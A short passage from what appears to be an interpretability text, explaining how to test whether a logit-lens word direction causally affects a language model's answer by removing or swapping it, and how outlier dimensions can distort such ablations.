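A word that passes these checks may still have no effect on the model's answer. Mazaheri found three components that changed the lens reading by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. To test a word such as "spider", a researcher can remove its lens direction while the model runs and see whether the answer changes, or replace it with the direction for "ant" and see whether the answer changes from eight legs to six. Directions for unrelated words of similar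 frequency serve as controls.

Outliers can also distort the test of removing a lens direction from the hidden state. If the direction has length 1 and 4,096 entries of equal size, each entry is about 0.016. An outlier of 1,000 then adds or subtracts about 16 in the dot product with the hidden state, while ordinary coordinates of size 1 with random signs contribute about 1 in total. The outlier would therefore mostly determine how much is subtracted when the direction is removed. A researcher can check for this by zeroing the direction's entries in the outlier dimensions, as with a probe's direction.
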